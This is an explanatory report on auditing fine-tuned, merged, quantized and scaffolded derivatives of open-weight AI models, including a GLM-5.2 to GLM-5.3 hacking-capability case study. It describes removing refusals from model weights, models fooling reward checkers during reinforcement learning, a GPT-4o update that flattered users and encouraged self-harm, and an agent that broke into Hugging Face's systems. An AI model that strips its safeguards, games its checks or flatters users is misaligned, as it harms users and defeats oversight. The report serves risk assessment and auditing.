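# Auditing third-party fine-tuning and added capabilities in released AI models

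## What is released, who modifies it and what an audit examines

AI developers usually test a model before they release it, and they publish some of the results. After release, other people may train the model further, connect it to tools, build agent software around it or strip out its safeguards, and the result can do things the developer never tested. Auditing these modifications means finding out what the changed versions can do, where they came from and who should have checked them.

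In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company trains a language model and tests its hacking skill. The model solves 3 of 40 practice break-ins and refuses nearly every plainly criminal request, so the company judges the risk low, says so in a report, and puts the model online for anyone to download. A security firm downloads it and trains it on several thousand worked examples of how to exploit software flaws. A testing business then builds this version into an agent that can browse the web and run terminal commands. A customer asks whether the agent could break into a company network.

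The original report is a poor guide to the firm's agent. It still accurately describes the file that the company tested, including the model's size and its performance without help. But the model solved 3 of the 40 exercises without the firm's training or a terminal, and nobody has measured its refusals since those were added. The customer cannot tell from the report whether the agent would solve 3 of the exercises or 30.

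### What a developer releases

A language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that determine what output it produces for a given input. A large model has many billions of them. The upstream developer, the organisation that trains and releases the original model, sets most of the weights in pre-training, when the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. The developer then usually trains the model to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Whichever version the developer releases is the base model for anyone who modifies it.

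Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on far less data. It produces a new file, often the same size as the old one, with somewhat different numbers.

An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common kind. For a block of weights W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), and the adapted model uses W + BA in place of W. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, the block has about 16.8 million weights and the adapter has 131,072, less than 1% as many. People can therefore share an adapter as a small download, separate from the model it changes, and quickly swap one for another.

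Two other operations change the weights without training. Quantization stores them at lower numerical precision, so the model fits on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the weights of several models, in the simplest case by taking a weighted average. A model produced by any of these operations is a derivative of its base model.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps a memory for it and calls it repeatedly until a task is finished. It doesn't change the model's weights, but the same model can answer trivia in a chat window or operate a computer depending on the scaffold. The agent in the invented case is a derivative inside a scaffold, so its makers changed both the weights and the software around them.

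### Degrees of access

A downstream developer is anyone who modifies a model that another organisation developed. The changes they can make depend on the access the upstream developer allows. In the table, "API" means a connection through which a customer's software calls a model running on the provider's servers.

| Access | What a downstream developer can change | What the upstream developer keeps |
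|---|---|---|
| Chat or API only | Prompts and, through the API, tools, memory and the rest of the scaffold | The weights, filters, usage logs and account checks, and the power to withdraw the model |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | All of that, plus the model's trained behaviour, by supplying examples | The same, plus the chance to inspect the training data and refuse the job |
| Downloadable weights | Anything, including the weights themselves and every filter around them | Licence terms, and little else |

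Customers can prompt closed models, and fine-tune some of them, past their safety measures, according to Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub and treats openness as a spectrum. The provider of a closed model can at least monitor its use and respond. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits modifications, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. These figures do not show how many organisations fine-tuned a model, and derivatives made on the service stay on the provider's servers, outside any public count.

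Developers cannot recall copies of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for the copies people have already downloaded of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

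Williams and colleagues point out that a downstream developer who has a model's weights may be better able to find and fix the risks of a modification than one who fine-tuned the model through an API and could not inspect its internals.

### The chain of actors

Williams and colleagues describe the business as a chain that begins with suppliers of computing power and data. Next is the upstream developer, such as Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A host, such as Hugging Face, GitHub or Amazon Bedrock, makes the model available to others. Downstream developers, ranging from individuals and academics to multinationals, adapt it. A distributor, such as Apple's App Store or OpenAI's GPT Store, delivers the finished application to users, who may be banks or hospital patients.

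In the invented case, the security firm and the testing business are both downstream developers because the definition covers scaffolding as well as training. In real chains, one company can hold several roles. OpenAI, for example, develops models and also runs a store for applications built on them. Partnership on AI adds that steps can repeat, run in parallel or be skipped, and that a host that also runs models for its customers can monitor use much as an application developer can.

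Auditing is difficult because no one in the chain sees all of it. A downstream developer may know little about how the base model was made, and can weaken its safeguards without noticing. Williams and colleagues argue that upstream developers are unlikely to predict or address the risks of every possible modification. Some of those risks arise when a legitimate improvement also makes the model more useful for causing harm. Under EU law, a modified model can already count as a new one, though in 2025 the EU's AI Office expected very few downstream developers to acquire duties that way.

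### How many derivatives there are

Hugging Face is the largest public platform for sharing models. In late October 2026 its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models, about half a million more than Wu, Yang and colleagues found when they crawled the platform on 28 February (*Learning From the Best*, 2026). The figure of 900,000 that Williams and colleagues took from the platform's documentation in 2025 is out of date.

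The best count of derivatives comes from *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,556,240 model records on 3 February 2026 and searched them for any declared parent. They found 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges, for a total of 653,042, or about 26% of everything on the platform. If that share has held, the October total includes roughly 800,000 derivatives.

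The true number is almost certainly higher. Uploaders don't have to name the base model, and nobody verifies what they enter. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier measurement in which more than 60% of models on the platform documented no parentage. Some of those models are originals with no parent to name, so the 60% cannot simply be added to the 26%.

Counts of derivatives for a single model family also vary by source. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reported that in August 2026 Hugging Face found 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. Alibaba runs its own sharing platform, which may explain part of the gap. By the end of November the Hugging Face count had passed 170,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

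Adapters make up 94,320 of the 134,553 Qwen derivatives in *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table on the platform. For Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, the figure is 37,779 out of 38,823, all built on 17 base models. Downloads are distributed differently. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of them to fine-tuned models, 16% to models given more pre-training and 4% to quantized ones. It also finds that 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from their origin, which matters more for audits.

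*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced 146 known derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 across five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own. Most of the derivatives were therefore built on someone else's modified version of the model. The study also found that, across the platform, models tend to have less documentation than the models they derive from.

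Very few of these models have many users. Among 967,002 repositories that were at least six months old and 300 MiB in size, Wu and colleagues found only 66,909 with two or more likes. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of the platform's mid-year report, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. An auditor could therefore cover most use by starting with a fairly short list. Misuse is harder to cover that way, since one person with one copy may be enough. Models without safeguards can also be prominent. In late October, 4 of the 30 models on the first page of Hugging Face's trending list had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. "Abliterated" means that someone has edited the model's weights to remove its refusals.

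### Why modification is worth having

Upstream developers lack the staff and specialist knowledge to adapt a model to every trade, and Williams and colleagues think downstream developers deliver much of the benefit. Their examples include Meditron, a family of models adapted for medicine, and a security firm that tunes a model to defend networks. This work is possible because fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training in the research they review.

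Small languages also need local work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The example is more about owning a model than fine-tuning one, but large developers have little reason to do that work for the broadcaster.

Security researchers sometimes need a model that its maker does not control. The AI Wire reports that after an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The staff completed the analysis with a quantized copy of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, running on their own machines.

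Modifications also cause real harm, though the evidence is uneven. Williams and colleagues found in 2025 that verifiable cases of damage by downstream developers were "surprisingly scarce", and suggested that it may be hard to prove a particular modification caused a particular harm. The evidence is stronger for image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

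### What a capability audit examines

An audit is a structured examination of a model or its developer that ends in a stated finding. A capability audit measures how well a model can do an important task, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. The auditor specifies the exact version of the model, chooses the tasks, and decides which tools the model gets, how many attempts and how much time it has, and whether the filters are on. The auditor then tries to bring out the model's best performance through prompting, tools or training, which is called elicitation. Without elicitation, a low score may reflect inadequate testing. The auditor should also count refusals separately, because a model can have a skill and still refuse to use it, and later training can change either the skill or the tendency to refuse without changing the other.

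A proper finding for the invented company might be that version 1.0, with no tools, ten attempts per exercise and two weeks of work on prompts, solved 3 of 40 exercises, below the limit of 20 that the company had set for open release. Three out of 40 is 7.5%, and with so few exercises the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 20%. That interval covers only chance variation in sampling similar exercises. It doesn't account for a different version or an added terminal, which are the changes the security firm and the testing business made. The customer's best course is to have someone rerun the 40 exercises on the agent as sold.

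In practice, it remains unsettled whose job that is. Partnership on AI's workshop gave the original developer primary responsibility for safety evaluations and gave those who adapt models and build applications a supporting role. It also recommended that outside auditors have controlled access to models and that their methods, results and limitations be recorded in writing, but noted that robust third-party auditing was still an open problem. In the invented case, only the supporting parties have the agent to test.

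## How further training adds capabilities to a released model

The security firm in the invented case trained its downloaded model on several thousand worked examples of exploiting software flaws. Suppose its version solves 12 of the 40 practice break-ins, while the original solved 3. The firm may have taught the model something new, made an unreliable skill reliable, or stopped the model from refusing. An auditor should treat these cases differently, and needs some knowledge of what the training does to tell them apart.

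### Training on worked examples

Supervised fine-tuning starts with a file of prompts, each paired with a good response. The firm's prompts might contain the source code of flawed programs, and its responses might give the exploits and the reasoning behind them. For each token (a short fragment of text) in a response, the training software calculates how likely the model was to produce that token and shifts the weights slightly to make it more likely.

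In *Select and Improve* (2026), training maximises the sum of log π(y | x) over all examples in the file, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Because of the logarithm, raising one response's probability from 1% to 10% adds as much to the sum as raising another's from 10% to 100%. The sum can therefore increase most through the responses the model is least likely to give.

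A model fine-tuned on examples learns to imitate them. Good examples of expert work are expensive, so developers often have a stronger model write them. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) describe a dispute over how well this works. Some researchers reported drastic improvements in small models trained this way. Others found that the small models' answers looked better but were hardly more accurate.

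Fine-tuning takes little computation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard estimate of 6NT arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and T is the number of tokens it processes in training. If the firm has 5,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, T is 30 million. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai used 27 trillion tokens of text in the first stage of training its GLM-5 model. N is the same in both cases, so fine-tuning GLM-5 on the firm's examples would take about 1/900,000 of the computation used in that first stage.

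### Training on tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning uses a set of tasks and an automatic way to check the results, such as a program that runs the model's code, so nobody has to write the answers. The model attempts each task, usually several times. The checker awards 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. In the notation of *Select and Improve*, training maximises the sum over all prompts x of E[R(x, y)], the average reward R when the model itself produces the response y.

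Because the model makes its own attempts, it can find a method that nobody has written down, but it can also find a way to fool the checker. Much of the work goes into preventing that. Z.ai's developer guide to a later model, *GLM-5.3*, explains how the company builds its tasks. AI agents collect patterns from real professional work and turn them into exercises, some of which would take an experienced engineer several days. Another agent attempts each exercise to confirm that it can be solved. Z.ai generates the checkers without access to the reference solution, then studies the attempts for shortcuts that earn the reward without solving the exercise. The process still needs a meaningful amount of human labour.

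*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, also covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, which suits tasks with no single right answer. People rank the model's responses, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward.

Reinforcement learning has trouble getting started on tasks the model never solves, because there is no success to reinforce. A model with a 4% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in eight attempts about 28% of the time (1 − 0.96⁸), but extra attempts don't help if the chance is 0%. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) shows this with Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. One fine-tuned version started with a 42.8% chance of giving the target answer. The original model and another fine-tuned version started at 0.0%, never produced the answer during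 training and made no progress. A downstream developer can get around this by first training the model on supervised examples, so that it sometimes succeeds, and then using reinforcement learning.

### Adapters and merges

Either kind of training can adjust all the weights or only an adapter. In LoRA, the method introduced earlier, the adapted block of weights is

W′ = W + BA

In the earlier example, with r set to 16, training adjusts only 0.8% as many weights as the block contains. B usually starts as all zeros, so W′ equals W until training begins. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, but its rows are all combinations of the same 16 patterns. An adapter can therefore change every number in the block, but only in a limited number of independent ways.

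That limit often reduces performance very little. Chan and colleagues report that LoRA cut the number of trained weights in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, by a factor of about 10,000 and seemed to perform as well as full fine-tuning. Training fewer weights also saves memory, because common training algorithms store several extra numbers for every weight they adjust. QLoRA saves more memory by quantizing the frozen weights, and Chan and colleagues report a 15-fold saving. According to *Large Language Models*, however, the QLoRA experiments didn't establish that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning at the larger scales.

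A developer can compute BA once and add it permanently to W instead of sharing the adapter separately. The resulting file has the same dimensions as the original and contains no separate adapter for an auditor to find.

Merging fine-tuned models can combine their skills with no further training. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same model, with weights W, to produce W + D₁ and W + D₂. Averaging them gives W + (D₁ + D₂)/2, which keeps half of each change, while adding both changes gives W + D₁ + D₂. The changes can interfere with each other, so the result may be worse than either fine-tuned model. But Chan and colleagues cite work that merged a model tuned on a language with one tuned for a task, and the result could do the task in that language. Merging requires no training data for the combined skill, so an auditor who inspects the data behind each fine-tuned model could miss it. In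 2023, however, Chan and colleagues considered it highly speculative that people could merge expert models in fields such as code and biology into one broadly capable system.

### New skills, latent skills and refusals

The firm's increase from 3 solved exercises to 12 could come entirely from fewer refusals. If the original model refused 30 of the 40 exercises and solved 3 of the other 10, while the new version attempted all 40 and solved 12, both solved 30% of the exercises they attempted. Williams and colleagues distinguish modifications that improve a model's capabilities from those that compromise its safety features, but one training run can do both. Where possible, the auditor should rerun the refused exercises with harmless wording.

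A latent skill is one that the original model already has but seldom shows. Auditors can reveal it through repeated attempts. If the model has a 2% chance of solving an exercise each time, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. Auditors can also put a few solved exercises in the prompt. If the original model solves most of the same exercises as the further-trained model under these conditions, the training mainly made the skill more reliable. That still matters because an attacker may get only one try, but the original audit should have found the skill.

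It is harder to show that a skill is new. An original model with a success rate of about 3% could still fail a hundred times in a row. The evidence for a new skill is stronger if the original fails after many attempts, with good prompts and no refusals, while the new version succeeds on exercises unlike anything in its training data. Without fresh exercises, the auditor can't distinguish a skill from a memorised solution.

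Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning can add. The lack of improvement from a 0% start suggests that it mostly amplifies things the model can already do occasionally, but that experiment used a fixed target answer. With a large set of graded tasks, success on easy ones could help the model learn slightly harder ones, and it might eventually improve far beyond its initial ability.

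Who should act depends on whether further training created the skill or exposed it. If the skill was latent, or hidden only by refusals, the upstream developer underestimated its own model and should test it again. If the skill is new, the developer's finding may have been correct for the original model, and the risk depends on who has the data, checkers and computing power to repeat the training.

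### Compute-equivalent gain

Scores on different tests have no common unit, so ten extra points in maths may be easier or harder to obtain than ten in hacking. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) convert score improvements into training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. They measure the score of a model trained with compute C, with and without an enhancement, then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

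Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 40%, and fine-tuning raises this to 55%. If an unmodified model of the same family would need 5 × 10²⁴ operations to score 55%, the gain is a factor of 5. If the fine-tuning took 10²¹ operations, it used 0.1% as much computation as the original training and replaced 4 × 10²⁴ operations of additional training, 4,000 times as many as it used.

Real cases usually give only a lower bound on the gain. In 2023, Meta researchers made Toolformer by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Toolformer has 6.7 billion weights, but it beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and maths and on questions about time. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests is above 20. On question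 answering, Toolformer beat a different model that took only 7 times as much compute to train, so the lower bound there is 7.

The table shows their estimates for enhancements that change the weights.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost, as a share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Above 20 on facts, maths and time | About 0.1% |
| WebGPT, trained to use a web browser | Above 13 on one question-answering test | About 0.01% |
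| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% |
| Training on carefully cleaned science and maths text | About 5 in science and technical subjects, above 67 in maths | About 10% |
| InstructGPT, trained on human examples and rankings | Above 3,900 at following instructions, above 130 on some language tests, none on many others | About 0.31% |

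Most of the enhancements the team reviewed, including prompting and scaffolding methods that don't change the model's weights, had a gain above 5. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These results come from published experiments on models from 2023 and earlier. The team ran no experiments of its own, had little confidence in any single estimate, and left open whether the gains would grow or shrink as models got larger.

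The InstructGPT figures are a good reason not to treat the measure as the amount a model learned. A run that used 0.31% of the original training compute could not plausibly have taught the model as much as training with 3,900 times the compute would have. More likely, GPT-3 already had most of the necessary knowledge, and the further training got it to answer the request instead of continuing the text. This is consistent with the lack of any gain on many other tests.

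### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is recent evidence that post-training can still add a great deal. Z.ai released the weights on 16 June 2026, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached the same conclusion with its own short hacking tasks, but found GLM-5.2 closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks.

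Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Its developer guide states that GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model, meaning the pre-trained model underneath both releases, and that post-training produced all the improvements. The *GLM-5.3* model card on Hugging Face repeats this, and KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports the same explanation from co-founder Tang Jie. Z.ai did not necessarily start from the finished GLM-5.2, so the comparison is between two rounds of post-training on the same base model.

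| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: trigger known software bugs | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench: build exploits for known browser-engine bugs | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym: exploits completed in two hours, of 869 | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym: exploits completed in six hours, of 869 | 39 | 130 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0: tasks on a computer's command line | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE: software engineering | 46.2 | 66.9 |

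Z.ai deliberately added data and exercises on finding vulnerabilities to the model's training, though it calls the model's hacking ability "emergent". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* also describes this training on cyber tasks. Z.ai says it was surprised that the model went beyond finding isolated flaws and began planning complete, multi-stage attacks that exploit them.

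The company observes that the gains are largest on the tests furthest along that process. Some of this could be because GLM-5.2 had little room left to improve on CyberGym. Comparing odds, the ratio of successes to failures, largely removes that problem. The odds rose about 1.6-fold on CyberGym and fourfold on the two-hour ExploitGym test, so the pattern holds.

Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 first averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. In 32 of the 41 tasks, according to the logs, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that scores its exploits. The institute changed three settings that govern how the test software handles the model's reasoning, including whether it feeds earlier reasoning back to the model. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 and GLM-5.2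 averaged 3.37. Because the institute changed all three settings together, it couldn't identify which one mattered most.

The corrected scores are 52.1% and 21.0% of the maximum, close to Z.ai's own figures. GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced level, control over what the program executes next, in 8 tasks, while GLM-5.2 never reached it. The institute confirmed each success by running the submitted code. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also found that the model could build complete exploits on its own.

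Fewer refusals probably explain little of the gain, because CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. GLM-5.2 completed 39 ExploitGym tasks in six hours, while GLM-5.3 completed 105 in two hours, so it is less likely that GLM-5.2 had the same skill and only needed more time. GLM-5.2 may still have had the skill in latent form, and testing for that would require giving it many separate attempts at each task.

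The results may also reflect memorisation. The Japanese test uses known bugs, and 日本時事新聞 reports the institute's warning that published analyses or exploit code may have been in the model's training data. The test also runs the browser engine alone, without the protections of a full browser.

Z.ai cites work on real software in which its models and several security teams found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. This is weaker evidence about GLM-5.3 than it looks, because the work began with GLM-5.2 and experts reviewed and screened the findings. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a technology company's blog post, reports that Z.ai had publicly disclosed only 53 of the vulnerabilities by 18 August.

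An earlier pair of models from the same company shows a similar gain. noze cites CyberGym leaderboard scores of 43.2% for GLM-5 and 68.7% for GLM-5.1, which Z.ai submitted using the same agent software for both. TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026) describes GLM-5.1 as a post-training refinement of GLM-5. If that description is correct, two of the company's successive releases gained substantial hacking ability without new pre-training.

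In both cases the upstream developer did the work, with its own staff, training exercises and computing power. The results therefore show how much post-training can add to a fixed pre-trained model, but not how much an outsider could afford to add. The model card gives GLM-5.3's size as 753 billion weights. It lists 37 quantized versions, so many people evidently want to run the model more cheaply, but only 3 fine-tuned ones.

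But an outsider can afford to repeat the measurement. The Japanese institute estimated the cost of model usage for all 41 tasks at $679, about $17 per task.

### What outside developers gain and lose

Outside developers tend to work on smaller models and narrower goals. Toolformer is an example, since Meta's researchers built it on GPT-J, a model they had not trained. Businesses were doing similar work by 2023, when Davidson and colleagues cited Klarity, a company that used post-training enhancements to help automate accounting.

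In 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek provided a larger example by fine-tuning Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on the output of its own reasoning model. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports that one of these fine-tuned models scored 46.7% on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, before further post-training. The paper's comparison starts from DeepSeek's version rather than Alibaba's, so it doesn't measure how much DeepSeek's fine-tuning improved the score.

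The same comparison shows that gains can be uneven. After post-training, a maths model from DeepSeek rose from 46.2% to 52.6% on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Its score on the AIME competition doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%, but that means it solved two of the 30 problems instead of one. A Mistral model improved from 78.2% to 84.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but it still solved none of the AIME problems, stayed at 12.5% on another competition and fell from 12.1% to 11.8% on a further maths test. An auditor who saw only the GSM8K result would overestimate how much the model had improved at maths.

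Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's general ability. *Large Language Models* notes that training on human feedback lowered scores on some benchmarks, even when the developers mixed in more pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, holds that reinforcement learning tends to leave general capabilities intact. Both can be true, since the effect depends on the data and on how much training changes the weights. Auditors should avoid relying on an average score, because a derivative that has become worse at history and better at writing exploits could be more dangerous than its base model despite a lower average.

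The price of a given improvement can fall quickly. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a method that fine-tunes LLaDA, an open-weight model, in 1.8 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. An earlier reinforcement-learning method needed more than 2,000 processor-hours for similar results. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the cost falls from over $6,000 to about $5. The tests were in areas such as maths, so the saving may not carry over to hacking or biology, where good training data and automatic checkers are harder to obtain.

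Fine-tuning also requires expertise, and AI agents are beginning to supply it. PostTrainBench measures how well an agent can post-train another model. GLM-5.2 scores 31.7 on it and GLM-5.3 scores 39.8, according to Z.ai's model card, so a developer who downloads GLM-5.3 also gets some help with modifying other models.

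## How tools and scaffolds add capabilities without changing the weights

In the invented case, the testing business gave the security firm's model a browser and a terminal but did not train it further. Its agent may still solve exercises that the firm's version fails, because a model without a terminal has to write a working exploit without running it.

### One cycle of a scaffold

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it can't open a web page or run a command by itself. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, carries out these actions for the model in a loop. It assembles a prompt containing the task, a description of each tool and the format for requesting one. The model proposes an action, such as a command that lists the services running on a machine. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the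 model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. ReAct, the standard simple scaffold, does little more than run this loop.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write the cycle as a formula. At each step the model draws an action from π(a | c(s)), where s is everything the agent has accumulated so far and c is the scaffold's rule for choosing which part of s to put in the prompt. The weights determine π, while the scaffold determines c and what happens to the action afterwards. The model keeps nothing between calls, so it cannot use anything in s that c leaves out.

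*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, divides the scaffold into six parts: what the model can observe, what enters the prompt, how the loop runs, which actions are possible, where files and notes are stored, and what checks the work. A developer can change any of these parts in an afternoon.

### What each addition contributes

Search gives the model facts that its weights don't contain, including facts published after its training. The scaffold sends a query to a search engine or a document collection and pastes the best matches into the prompt. This helps only if the search finds the right passage. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested customer-service agents in a simulated bank. When the agents had to search for the bank's rules, they broke a rule in 10.3% of the episodes where the search returned a relevant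 section and in 17.1% of those where it didn't.

Code execution lets a model calculate exactly and test whether its answer works. Huyut's agents kept failing on rules that involve counting days, such as a 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan. A few lines of code would get these right. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that agents that used tools to check their work, for example by writing tests, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Some of that difference may be because easy tasks are also easy to check.

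The form of a tool also matters. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took a simple agent that had only a command line and added dedicated tools for finding, reading and editing files. The agent could already do all of this with ordinary commands, but its scores on ProgramBench, which tests writing a whole program from scratch, rose by 4.6 points with one model and 3.5 with another. But more tools are not always better. Zhang and colleagues cite an agent at the software company Vercel whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% after the company cut its tools from 15 to 2.

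Memory lets an agent continue after its history no longer fits in the prompt. The scaffold saves notes to files or replaces old steps with a summary, though a summary can omit important information. In Hu and colleagues' tests, compressing the history cut the text the models read by 54% and 77% but lowered their scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points. They suggest that the summaries dropped requirements and debugging details that the agent needed later.

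A scaffold can also run several instances of the same model with different instructions, such as a planner, a worker and a reviewer. Hu and colleagues gained 5.9 and 4.5 points from helpers designed for ProgramBench, while helpers with generic roles, such as "architecture design", made results worse. In Huyut's bank, a second instance of the agent's model reviewed the agent's actions and could block them. This reduced rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without causing more refusals of legitimate requests. The reviewer did not help with the 14-day rule, probably because it miscounted the days in the same way as the agent.

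### Repeated sampling

Another way to get more from a model is to request many complete attempts and keep the best. The earlier calculations for skills that a model seldom shows gave the chance of success as 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, for K attempts that each succeed with probability p. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that something reliably picks out the successful one, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, but both assumptions often fail in practice.

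*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solves problems in the MATH collection 27% of the time on average. Applied to this average, the formula predicts at least one success in ten tries on 96% of the problems. The measured success rates for individual problems give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Similarly, a model that solves half the problems 54% of the time and the other half never also averages 27%, but it can't solve more than half of them however many attempts it gets. An auditor should therefore estimate the success rate separately for each problem.

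Choosing the right attempt is a separate problem. With enough samples, the same Llama model produced a correct answer to 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a similar gap on a set of hard problems. A single attempt was right 24% of the time, and 69% of the problems had at least one right answer among 16 attempts, but the selection method chose a right answer for only 38%. Going from 8 attempts to 16 added almost nine points to the share of problems with at least one right answer, but only about a tenth of a point to the share for which the method chose one.

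*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that the extra right answers from repeated sampling are useful only with a checker that can certify them, and that few fields have one. Its examples of checkers are test suites for code and proof assistants for mathematics. Hacking attempts can often be checked too, since an attacker can run an exploit and see whether it works. Someone asking for help with a laboratory procedure may need an experiment to find out which of 16 answers is right. Repeated sampling should therefore add more to a model's usefulness for hacking than for laboratory work.

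An imperfect checker limits the gain from drawing more attempts. Suppose 10% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts all the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts it accepts 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 69% of the time. Drawing another 1,000 attempts doesn't change that percentage.

### Comparisons that hold the model fixed

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models. One was ReAct, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before acting on it. GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones, with three attempts at each, and preregistered the predictions.

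Changing the scaffold had the largest effect on Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 56% on the harder questions with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds on the same questions was only 6 points.

Two details make the 28-point gap less certain. It excludes attempts interrupted by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. ReAct also had different tools, including a web browser in place of a search tool. The other two scaffolds had identical tools and gave Opus about the same advantage over ReAct, so much of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffolds organise the work.

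Zhang and colleagues collected larger and smaller gaps from public results. All the tests in the table are of coding or command-line work.

| Test | Model | Change of scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General-purpose scaffold to SWE-Agent, built for coding | 34% to 68% |
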